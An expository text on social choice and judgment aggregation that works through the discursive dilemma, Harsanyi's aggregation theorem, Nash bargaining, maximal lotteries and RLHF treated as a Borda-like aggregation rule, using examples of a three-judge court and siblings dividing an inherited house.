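The simplest way to keep the answers consistent is to vote on some questions and deduce the answers to the others. A court that votes on the premises can give reasons that support its verdict, which helps the parties and later courts. But the court may reach a verdict that most or all of its judges reject. List and Pettit also point out that one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion, so members must agree on which questions count as premises.

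A court that votes only on the conclusion follows the majority's verdict but may be unable to give reasons for it. To rule for the defendant in the example, the court must deny that there was a contract, that there was a breach, or both, and the vote on liability doesn't determine which.

Which method favours a yes depends on how the conditions combine. When a yes requires every condition to hold, voting on the premises produces a yes at least as often as voting on the conclusion. When any one condition is enough, voting on the conclusion produces a yes at least as often. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) gives the example of an appellant who deserves a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second and a third accepts neither. The judges grant the retrial if they vote on the conclusion,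 but refuse it if they vote on each ground separately, because only one judge accepts each ground.

If the premises are matters of fact, we can also compare the methods by accuracy, as with Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose three judges each have an independent 0.7 probability of being right about each premise. The table shows how often the court reaches the right verdict on liability.

| The truth | Premises first | Conclusion first |
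|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so he is liable | 61% | 49% |
| Only one holds | 83% | 89% |
| Neither holds | 95% | 98% |

If *p* and *q* are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, both methods are right about 81% of the time. Voting on the conclusion protects defendants who aren't liable, and voting on the premises does more for claimants with a good case.

The two methods differ more in a large court. A judge finds a liable defendant liable only if they get both premises right, which has probability 0.49. Because this is below one half, the chance that the court correctly finds the defendant liable falls towards zero as judges are added if they vote on the conclusion, but rises towards one if they vote on each premise.

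Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges discuss which method suits the case and then vote on it in a "metavote". The judges would consider, among other things, whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and how serious the consequences are. This works if they vote on those grounds. If they vote for whichever method gives the verdict they want, judges 2 and 3 will choose to vote on the conclusion, and the verdict will be the same as if the court had voted on the conclusion directly.

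### Who gains from the order of questions

Many groups can't consider all their questions at once. They take them in turn and treat earlier decisions as settled, because of precedent, the cost of reversing a policy or the embarrassment of breaking a promise. This keeps their answers consistent, but the order of the questions can determine what they decide.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) gives the example of a three-member government. The members agree that the government can increase spending on any two of education, health and defence without raising taxes, but not on all three.

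| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government votes on taxes first, it unanimously rules out an increase. It then approves more money for education and health, but has to refuse more for defence. If it leaves taxes until last, it approves all three spending increases and must raise taxes, which every member opposes.

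In both cases the government overrules its members only on the last question. The chair can therefore get more for defence by putting taxes last, or prevent it by putting defence last, without changing anyone's mind.

Members can also exploit a fixed order. Suppose the group votes on taxes first and defence last, and member 3 cares most about defence. She supports spending more on health but votes against it, which defeats the increase and leaves room in the budget for defence.

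List proves that, for a group that would otherwise decide every question by majority, the order in which it takes the questions can reverse an answer if and only if the separate majority answers are inconsistent. If the order makes no difference, no single member can gain by voting insincerely. This second result assumes that, when comparing two outcomes, members never prefer the one that goes against their own views on every question where the two differ.

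Some patterns of opinion guarantee consistent group answers. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line, perhaps from left to right politically, so that on every question all the yes votes are at one end and all the no votes at the other. The middle member is then in every majority, so the group's answers are the same as hers and just as consistent. The three judges can't be lined up this way in any order. Discussion may bring a group closer to such an arrangement, but it isn't guaranteed to produce one.

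### Supermajorities and silence

A group can also require a large enough share of its members to accept a statement before the group does. With *k* questions, counting a statement and its negation as one question, a required share above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. At least one member then accepts everything the group accepts, and because her answers are consistent, so are the group's. The same threshold rules out cycles over *k* options for the same reason.

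This rule can leave questions undecided. The court has three questions, so a finding needs the support of more than two-thirds of its judges, which means all three. The judges are not unanimous on the contract, the breach or liability, so the court reaches no finding on any of them. The defendant then goes free only if that is the default.

A supermajority rule doesn't guarantee deductive closure, which requires a group to accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts. In a court of 100 with the same three questions, 70 judges might accept *p* and 70 accept *q* while only 40 accept both. The court then accepts *p* and *q* separately but takes no position on "*p* and *q*". If it deduces "*p* and *q*" from its other two answers, it adopts a conclusion that 60 of its judges reject.

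### The nearest consistent answers

Another repair works like the Kemeny rule, but with answers instead of rankings. It picks the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with the members' votes, counted question by question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such distance-based rules to computer science, where researchers use them to merge conflicting databases.

| Possible answers for the court | Disagreements with judges 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
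|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 0 + 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 2 + 0 + 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 + 2 + 0 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 |

The three judges' result is a three-way tie, so the court still needs a tie-break. In a larger court, differences in the margins may prevent a tie. If three judges vote as judge 1 did, two as judge 2 did and two as judge 3 did, the contract and the breach each pass by five votes to two, while liability fails by only four to three. Under the rule, the court overrides the narrowest majority, the one against liability, and finds the defendant liable.

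This rule gives no question priority, but whoever writes the list of questions gains some of the power that the chair had over their order. Suppose the original three judges keep their views of the case but also vote on whether the defendant must pay damages, which the law requires if and only if he is liable. The verdict now counts twice. The answers that make him liable have six disagreements with the judges' votes, and the two sets that deny just one premise have five each, so he is found not liable.

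### Does the group have a mind of its own?

Under most of these repairs, the votes on a question no longer determine the group's answer to it. In a second court, judge 3 might agree with judge 2 that there was a contract but no breach. The judges would again vote two to one against liability. But if both courts vote on the premises, the original court finds the defendant liable and the second does not.

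List and Pettit conclude in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a statement cannot in general be determined by its members' judgments on that statement alone. It depends on their judgments on the whole set of linked statements. They regard this as compatible with group agency being "nothing mysterious", because the group's judgments depend only on what its members contribute and how they organise themselves.

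They also argue that we should treat some groups as agents in their own right. In Lars Moen's summary, a group that holds judgments few or none of its members share must have considerable control over those judgments, and we miss this control if we look only at the members.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that the argument is invalid. A group may often have to believe what few of its members believe, and its belief in one statement may depend on their attitudes to others, but it doesn't follow that nobody can predict the group's beliefs from facts about its members. Anyone who knows the court's procedure and how each judge voted on every question, not just on liability, can work out the verdict in a few seconds without assuming that the court has a mind of its own.

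Strategic voting is another problem. Suppose judges 2 and 3 care only about freeing the defendant. When the court votes on the premises, judge 2 can vote that the contract was invalid, even though he believes it was valid. The defendant then goes free, just as he would if the court voted on the conclusion. In this case, the judges' aims explain the verdict better than the court's procedure does.

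A group can even adopt a belief that all its members know to be false. Suppose the siblings agree to sell if the roof needs replacing and the offer is fair. All three know that the roof needs replacing, but Ben and Carla want to keep the house, and neither knows how the other will vote on the offer. To improve the chance of blocking the sale, both vote that the roof is sound, and this becomes the family's official view.

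This objection is serious for small groups whose members care mainly about one outcome. It is weaker against a court whose judges must publish their reasons and answer each question honestly, and it doesn't show that a group of sincere voters can't be an agent.

The siblings' solicitor doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute, but she does need to know in advance which instructions she may set aside. If she polls her clients on each question separately, she may receive instructions that she can't carry out together.

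## Combining strengths of preference, bargaining and lotteries

So far the siblings' solicitor has known only how her clients vote or rank the plans. If she also knew how strongly they felt, she could give each plan a combined score and choose the plan with the highest score. Plans can still tie, but scores can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as majority votes can.

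The standard way to measure strength of preference uses gambles. Suppose Ana likes selling best, waiting least and letting somewhere in between. We give selling a utility of 1 and waiting a utility of 0. If Ana is indifferent between letting for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of selling and a 0.3 chance of waiting, then letting has a utility of 0.7. Someone who is indifferent when the chance of selling is 0.2 ranks the plans the same way but likes letting much less.

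The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to expected utility theory, a rational person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Under the theory's independence axiom, if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when both are given the same chance of some third outcome.

### Harsanyi's theorem

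In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi applied this theory to a whole group. Suppose that every principal obeys expected utility theory and so does the representative. Suppose also that the representative respects unanimity, so that it prefers one gamble to another whenever some principal does and no principal has the opposite preference. It must also be indifferent whenever all the principals are. The representative's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs,

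*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

with every weight above zero. (Harsanyi's first version required only the part about indifference, which allows zero or negative weights.)

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for the two-person case that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose the solicitor is dividing the contents of the house between Ana and Ben. Let (*a*, *b*) be an outcome with utility *a* for Ana and *b* for Ben, where 0 is the worst each could get and 1 the best, and set *U*(0, 0) = 0.

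Compare two coin tosses. The first gives (*a*, *b*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (*a*, 0) on heads and (0, *b*) on tails. Either way, Ana has a half chance of *a* and Ben has a half chance of *b*, so neither minds which coin the solicitor tosses. The solicitor must therefore be indifferent too, which means that

*U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(*a*, 0) + *U*(0, *b*).

Ana is also indifferent between (*a*, 0) and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability *a* and (0, 0) otherwise, and Ben gets 0 in every case. So *U*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *U*(1, 0), and by the same argument for Ben, *U*(0, *b*) = *b* × *U*(0, 1). If we write *w*₁ for *U*(1, 0) and *w*₂ for *U*(0, 1), then *U*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*.

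This proof works only if every combination of outcomes is possible, including the ones where Ana does well and Ben gets nothing. Harsanyi assumed this without saying so. Later proofs avoid the assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a representative that only nearly respects unanimity still has a utility close to a weighted sum.

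### Where the weights come from

Under the theorem, the solicitor must use some weights, but the theorem doesn't determine which ones. The 0 and 1 are only labels for Ana's worst and best outcomes, so the solicitor could double all of Ana's utilities and halve Ana's weight without changing the result. If she sets both weights to 1, she is judging that going from the worst outcome to the best matters as much for Ana as for Ben. The gambles used to measure each person's utilities provide no information about whether it does.

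Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle makes sense only if we can compare one person's level with another's. Harsanyi thought that moral people must act as if they could make such comparisons, even when they lack the facts to make them well. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also needs conditions beyond Harsanyi's to reach equal weights.

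Money can be a misleading scale for comparing how strongly people want something. Suppose a sale is worth £50,000 to Ana and costs Ben and Carla £5,000 each. The net gain is £40,000, but if Ana is rich, she may want the sale less than Ben wants to avoid it.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that utility, as measured by people's choices between gambles, need not equal well-being. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, as it could be for people who dislike risk. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.16, even though total well-being is the same. Sen called Harsanyi's theorem "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report.

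Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no definite numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. This is a good defence against the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities, but it doesn't help the solicitor with the weights, which Greaves treats as a separate problem.

### Fair chances and equal outcomes

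Suppose Ana and Ben want their grandmother's clock equally strongly and have equal weights. Giving it to either of them scores 1. Tossing a coin for it also scores 1, so the solicitor has no reason to prefer the toss. Most people would think the toss fairer than handing the clock to Ana. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces criticism of the theorem to the economist Peter Diamond, who in 1967 rejected independence for choices made on behalf of a group. Under independence, a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either.

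Another objection to the first step of the proof is based on equality of results. Let *a* and *b* both be 1. The first coin toss then leaves Ana and Ben equal however it lands, while the second always gives one of them everything and the other nothing. Someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first toss, although Ana and Ben are each indifferent between the two. Greaves notes that such a person has a principled reason to reject the unanimity condition.

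A defender of Harsanyi can reply that these examples describe the outcomes in too little detail. Losing the clock in a fair toss may be less bad for Ben than being passed over. If losing the toss has a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, the toss scores 1.1 and the solicitor should use it. This reply works for people who mind how others treat them, but not if Ben is perfectly indifferent to how he is treated and the solicitor still owes him a chance.

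### Sum, minimum and product

A representative can also build fairness into its scoring rule. The table uses ratings from 0 to 10 taken from an experiment in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026), in which AI models chose for two people.

| Option | First person | Second person | Sum | Lower rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
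| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Choosing the option with the highest sum of ratings gives C, which the second person loves and the first barely tolerates. Choosing by the lower of the two ratings, or by their product, gives D. A, B and E can be ruled out because D is at least as good for both people and better for one. That leaves C and D. A weighted sum favors C if the first person has less than five-eighths of the total weight, and D if that person has more.

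All this assumes that both people mean the same thing by a 4. Suppose the first person is a cautious rater, so we multiply their ratings by five. The sum now picks D instead of C, by 24 points to 14. The minimum now picks C instead of D, because C's lower rating has risen to 5 while D's is still 4. The product still picks D, because multiplying one person's ratings by five multiplies every product by five.

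Adding up ratings also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the first person claims to rate D at 10 and every other option at 0, D beats C by 14 to 9. If the second person then does the same for C, C and D tie at 10 each, and the ratings contain no more information than two opposed votes.

The minimum and the product both conflict with Harsanyi's conditions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two people can have 4 units of utility each, or toss a coin for 10 units, with nothing for the loser. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 5 units to each on average. But the product of their utilities is 16 for the safe option and 0 whichever way the coin lands, so a representative that maximises the expected product chooses the safe option, against both people's preferences.

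The representative could instead multiply the expected utilities, which gives 25 for the toss. This respects people's wishes, but the representative then values the toss above either of its possible results, which expected utility theory forbids. Using the minimum has the same problem. A rule of this kind must give up either unanimity or independence, and anyone persuaded by the example of the clock may be happy to give up independence.

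### The disagreement point as everyone's veto

The product rule comes from bargaining theory, where it bears the name of the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. The full rule multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If the disagreement point is (*d*₁, *d*₂), it picks the option with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

leaving out any option that puts someone below their *d*. The table took both fallbacks to be zero.

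The disagreement point gives every party a veto, because anyone who expects less than their fallback can refuse and bring it about. It is therefore the default of earlier sections, with a number for each person. Under this rule, a fallback affects the choice even when nobody uses it. If the second person's fallback rises from 0 to 3, D is still an improvement for both people, but the gains from C now multiply to 1 × 6 = 6 and the gains from D to 4 × 1 = 4, so the choice moves to C. If the fallbacks are 2 and 5, no option satisfies both people, and the rule gives their representative nothing to choose.

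The product can also settle how the siblings bargain over the house. If the sale needs everyone's consent, the three of them have a £40,000 gain to divide. The product of three numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are equal, so each sibling should end up about £13,333 better off. Ana therefore pays Ben and Carla about £18,333 each, far less than the £35,000 Ben might have demanded. This assumes that each sibling values an extra pound the same however much money they already have.

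In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. He points out that they need more than efficiency, which means that no change could help one party without hurting the other. A machine that serves only one party is efficient, but the other party would never agree to it. He also warns that each party has an incentive to exaggerate its fallback. For example, Ben can claim to have a tenant waiting, and the solicitor may find it hard to check.

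### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals agree about probabilities. It fails if they don't, as Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Critch gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

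If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, although neither cares about the colour. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a bet on trivia, which makes the answer matter to whoever has to pay.

A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't do this. If Alice has between a third and two-thirds of the weight, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If she has more than two-thirds, it always gives her the whole cake, and if she has less than a third, it always gives it to Bob. At exactly a third or two-thirds, it may vary its choice, but one person still expects no more than 20.

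The solution is to choose the whole policy before the robot sees anything. An efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of what the principals expect, each by their own beliefs. Split that sum up by what the robot might observe. For each observation *o*, the robot should choose the action that maximises

*w*₁ *P*₁(*o*) × (Alice's expected utility given *o*) + *w*₂ *P*₂(*o*) × (Bob's expected utility given *o*),

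where *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to that observation. Each principal's weight therefore grows with how well they predicted what the robot saw. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio becomes nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. If both had made the same predictions, the ratio would never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

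The shift can become extreme. If Alice gives each of ten successive observations a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives each 0.5, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of about 110. Bob's wishes then hardly count, even on questions unrelated to his mistakes. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents a version of the result and studies a simple agent that works this way.

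A representative may have reason not to honour such a bet. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue, in Greaves's summary, that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. Alice and Bob agree on the colour policy only because they hold opposite beliefs, and at most one of them can be right. If they shared any single probability of red, their expected utilities under the bet would add up to 30, compared with 40 if the robot splits the cake, so at least one of them would expect to do better with half a cake.

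Critch answers that the parties must either accept shifting weights or pass up a deal that both want. He assumes that each already knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change their mind. (If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should first find out what it is.) This makes sense for two governments that negotiate a treaty knowing how their beliefs differ. But a solicitor has a duty to look after her clients, so she would do better to tell them that one of them is about to lose a cake.

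### Principals with different patience

Principals can agree about every fact and still disagree about how much the future matters. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners, also called Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each loses $1 million that year and earns $6 million every year after. Alice values a dollar next year at two-thirds of a dollar this year, and Bob values it at one-third. The table shows how much each owner values each plan at the start, in millions of dollars.

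| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the highest total comes from waiting exactly two years. The manager must therefore keep count of the years, because a manager who restarts the calculation every year will always find it best to wait two more, and will never expand. A manager who can't keep count can still get a total of about 13.67 by expanding with probability 1/4 each year, which is better than either expanding at once or never expanding.

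The reason is another shift in weights. Viewed from the start, a dollar in year *t* counts (2/3)ᵗ if it goes to Alice and (1/3)ᵗ if it goes to Bob, so her relative weight doubles every year and grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best plan always ends up following the most patient principal and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. They also show that a computer can find this plan efficiently unless some discount rates are nearly equal.

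Bob gave up his influence here because he cared little about distant years. He didn't lose it by being wrong about anything. He may care much more when those years arrive, and the manager then has to choose between the plan Bob accepted and what Bob now wants.

### Choosing by lottery

Combined scores can tie, and a group may not trust anyone to compare its members' feelings. In either case, a lottery can keep anonymity and neutrality by giving the options equal chances instead of fixing the answer.

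The simplest lottery draws one ballot at random, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. When the four siblings split evenly over the sale, this is the same as a coin toss. When they had five plans, three of them put selling first and Carla put sharing first, so the draw would pick selling three times in four and sharing one time in four. It would never pick letting, even though everyone but Carla ranked it above sharing.

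A rule that uses only people's first choices can leave everybody worse off, because it ignores compromises. Suppose Ana gives selling a utility of 1, letting 0.9 and waiting 0, while Ben gives waiting 1, letting 0.9 and selling 0. Random dictatorship gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, but letting would give each 0.9. Such a rule can therefore violate the unanimity condition that Harsanyi started from.

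Maximal lotteries use the majority margins between pairs of options. A lottery is maximal if its pick has an average margin of zero or more against every fixed option. In the siblings' cycle, selling beats letting, letting beats waiting and waiting beats selling, each by one vote. Let *s*, *l* and *r* be the lottery's probabilities of selling, letting and waiting.

The lottery gains a vote against selling when it picks waiting and loses one when it picks letting, so *r* must be at least *l*. Similarly, the comparison with letting requires *s* to be at least *r*, and the comparison with waiting requires *l* to be at least *s*. All three conditions can hold only if each probability is one-third.

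Random dictatorship gives the same answer there, but the two methods give different answers when the margins differ. In Young's example with 60 voters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24 and c beats a by 10.

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 38.3% | 31.7% | 30% |
| Maximal lottery | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Option a does well in the maximal lottery because only c beats it, and c is risky to pick because it loses so heavily to b. Ranked pairs, Kemeny and Borda all chose b from the same ballots, so a group considering a lottery still has to argue over which rule to use. If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it. If two options tie, every lottery between them is maximal, and the neutral choice is a fair coin toss.

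### Bad luck and second thoughts

Equal chances don't give equal results. The maximal lottery picks c about one time in seven, although 42 of the 60 voters prefer b. Luck matters less over many small decisions than in a one-time decision like the sale of the siblings' house. A sibling with a one-third chance of winning each of 100 separate draws will usually win between 24 and 43 of them.

A lottery also leaves people with a reason to reopen the question. If the siblings' draw picks selling, Ben and Carla, who both prefer waiting, could vote to draw again. In a cycle, a majority could do the same after any result. Even the solicitor may have second thoughts. If she tossed a coin for the clock because a toss is fairer than giving it to Ana, and the coin lands for Ana, she must again choose between giving Ana the clock and tossing a coin.

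She can answer that Ben has already had his chance, which makes the second choice different from the first. But she must then remember the first toss and treat it as binding. Critch makes the same assumption about his machine, which may pick a policy at random at the start but does so "once and for all". A representative who wasn't bound by the first toss could advertise the house for sale one week and sign up tenants the next. The siblings should therefore use a single coin toss for the whole plan, agree beforehand to carry out the result, and watch the solicitor toss the coin.

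## Training one AI model on the judgments of many people

The siblings' solicitor can telephone the few people she acts for, but the developer of an AI chatbot trains one language model for millions of users and learns much of what they want from annotators, people who compare the model's answers. The annotators often disagree, but the model learns a single way of answering. People usually describe the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a way to estimate how good an answer is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that RLHF is also an aggregation rule when annotators want different things.

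### From comparisons to a trained model

The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answers *y* and *z* have rewards *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*), an annotator prefers *y* with probability

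σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The developer looks for the rewards that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which adds up

log(1 + exp(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))))

over all the comparisons. A comparison adds little to the loss if the winner's reward is well above the loser's, and a lot if it is well below. If there are only two answers and three annotators in five prefer *y*, the best fit puts *y* ahead by about 0.41, which predicts exactly 60%.

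The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model, which is the model before this step. If the training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

(its probability under the base model) × exp(*β* × *r*(*y*)),

where *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was in the base model. The base model therefore acts as the default when the annotators' votes tie.

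### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

Suppose we know, for every pair of answers to one prompt, the share *P*(*y*, *z*) of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*. If every pair counts equally and the reward model can give each answer any score, the rewards rank the answers exactly as the Borda rule does.

To prove this, write *d* for *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*). The pair adds

−*P*(*y*, *z*) log σ(*d*) − (1 − *P*(*y*, *z*)) log σ(−*d*)

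to the loss, and the slope of this expression as *d* rises is σ(*d*) − *P*(*y*, *z*). At the minimum, a tiny change in *r*(*y*) makes no difference, so the slopes for all the pairs that include *y* must add up to zero. Therefore

Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Σ *P*(*y*, *z*), adding up over every other answer *z*.

The right side is the Borda score of *y*, divided by the number of annotators. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if *y* were also compared with itself, turns the left side into *f*(*r*(*y*)), where *f*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all the answers *z*. This function is the same for every answer and always rises with *t*, so an answer with a higher reward also has a higher Borda score.

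The proof requires a minimum at finite rewards. Developers can guarantee one by adding a small penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) × *r*(*y*)² for each answer. The left side of the equation then gains the term λ*r*(*y*) and still rises with the reward, so the ranking still follows the Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on chess tournaments.

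In the earlier example with five voters, three ranked the options a, b, c and two ranked them b, c, a. If these are answers to a prompt and the base model gives each the same probability, training has this effect:

| Answer | First places | Borda points | Fitted reward | Probability if *β* = 1 | Probability if *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 6 | 0 | 38% | 5% |
| b | 2 | 7 | 0.31 | 51% | 95% |
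| c | 0 | 2 | −1.24 | 11% | Under 0.1% |

Three out of five annotators prefer a to b, but the fitted rewards predict that 58% will prefer b to a. With strong optimisation, the trained model hardly ever gives the answer that the majority ranks first.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues tested this pattern on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). They asked the model for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons by simulated annotators, who were split 60–40 as in the example. After RLHF, the model chose the colour in b's position almost every time. When they removed the third colour, it chose the majority's favourite. The experiment shows that actual training can behave as the proof predicts, though its one-word answers and simulated annotators make it much simpler than training a real chatbot.

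Because the Borda rule favours compromises, it can rank bland answers above ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the training loss, along with any deliberate safety training, may be partly responsible when a chatbot sounds like "the safe average".

### Majority labels and tied labels

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every *P*(*y*, *z*) then becomes 1 or 0, and the same proof shows that the rewards rank answers by how many pairwise contests they win, as the Copeland rule does. In the example, a beats both b and c, so it comes first. But a vote of three to two counts as much as a unanimous one.

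*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares reward training in general to the Copeland rule. The comparison is correct for majority labels, but the proof above shows that reward training follows a different rule when the developer keeps every annotator's vote.

Many data sets have only one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows pairwise majorities in this case. But the majority here is just one person's choice, which may not match what most people want. If we draw a voter at random from the example separately for each pair, b wins both its contests with probability 0.4 and a wins both its contests with probability 0.36. Otherwise, the three labels form a cycle.

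When an even number of annotators split equally over a pair, the developer can count half a win for each answer, and the proof still holds. Tossing a coin for the label also treats the answers alike, but it makes a two-two split look the same as a four-zero vote. If the developer drops the pair, different answers face different opponents, so the rewards may not follow the number of wins. Some annotators have no preference but must choose anyway. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that if these annotators choose at random, their votes average half a win for each answer. Since people may favour whichever answer comes first, the developer should also shuffle the order.

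Answers can tie, just as labels can. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues gave their simulated annotators preferences that formed a majority cycle, all three colours had equal Borda scores, but RLHF still produced a model that always named green. Random variation in training can give one colour a slightly higher reward, and optimisation then turns that small lead into near certainty. The tie was settled by chance, as it was when the siblings watched their solicitor toss a coin, but here nobody saw it happen.

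### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often gives the same answer many times in slightly different words. In the example, c could be a paraphrase of b that everyone finds slightly clumsier. With only a and b to choose from, a wins by three votes to two. Adding the paraphrase gives b five more points and a only three, so b wins although nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that near-duplicate answers can distort the rewards produced by standard reward fitting, even when annotators split almost evenly between an answer and its copy. Each copy adds wins for the rivals that usually beat it. The paper proposes weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. An answer and its near-duplicate then split the weight the answer would have had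 alone, so adding the duplicate has little effect on the rewards.

In a test by Procaccia and colleagues, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but adding near-duplicates put art first. The weighted version's results hardly changed. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

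The fix also requires a measure of distance between answers. Whoever chooses the measure decides whether two answers are different options or the same option worded differently, much as the siblings had to decide whether a second buyer's offer was a separate option.

### When the model overrules a unanimous preference

A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that the model can therefore rank *w* above *x* even when every annotator prefers *x* to *w*. The theorem applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the model is trained with any of a broad class of loss functions, including Bradley-Terry. Later work extends it to more flexible reward models.

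Here is a small example. The reward model sees only how formal and how accurate each answer is.

| Answer | Formality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | 0 | 0 |
| *x* | 0 | 0.1 |
| *y* | 1 | −1 |
| *z* | 3 | 0 |

Two annotators like formality and a third dislikes it equally strongly. All three like accuracy, but give it a tenth as much weight as formality. The first two therefore rank the answers *z*, *y*, *x*, *w*, and the third ranks them *x*, *w*, *y*, *z*. All three prefer *x* to *w*, but minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives formality a weight of about 0.29 and accuracy a weight of about −0.15, which puts *w* above *x*.

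The reason is that *y* and *z* each beat *w* by two votes to one, although *z* is three times as formal as *y*. Formality alone can't explain why *y* does so well. The only other distinguishing feature of *y* is its low accuracy, so the fit rewards inaccuracy. Any single annotator's weights would have ranked *x* and *w* correctly, as would a reward model that fits a separate score to each answer.

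### What comparisons leave out

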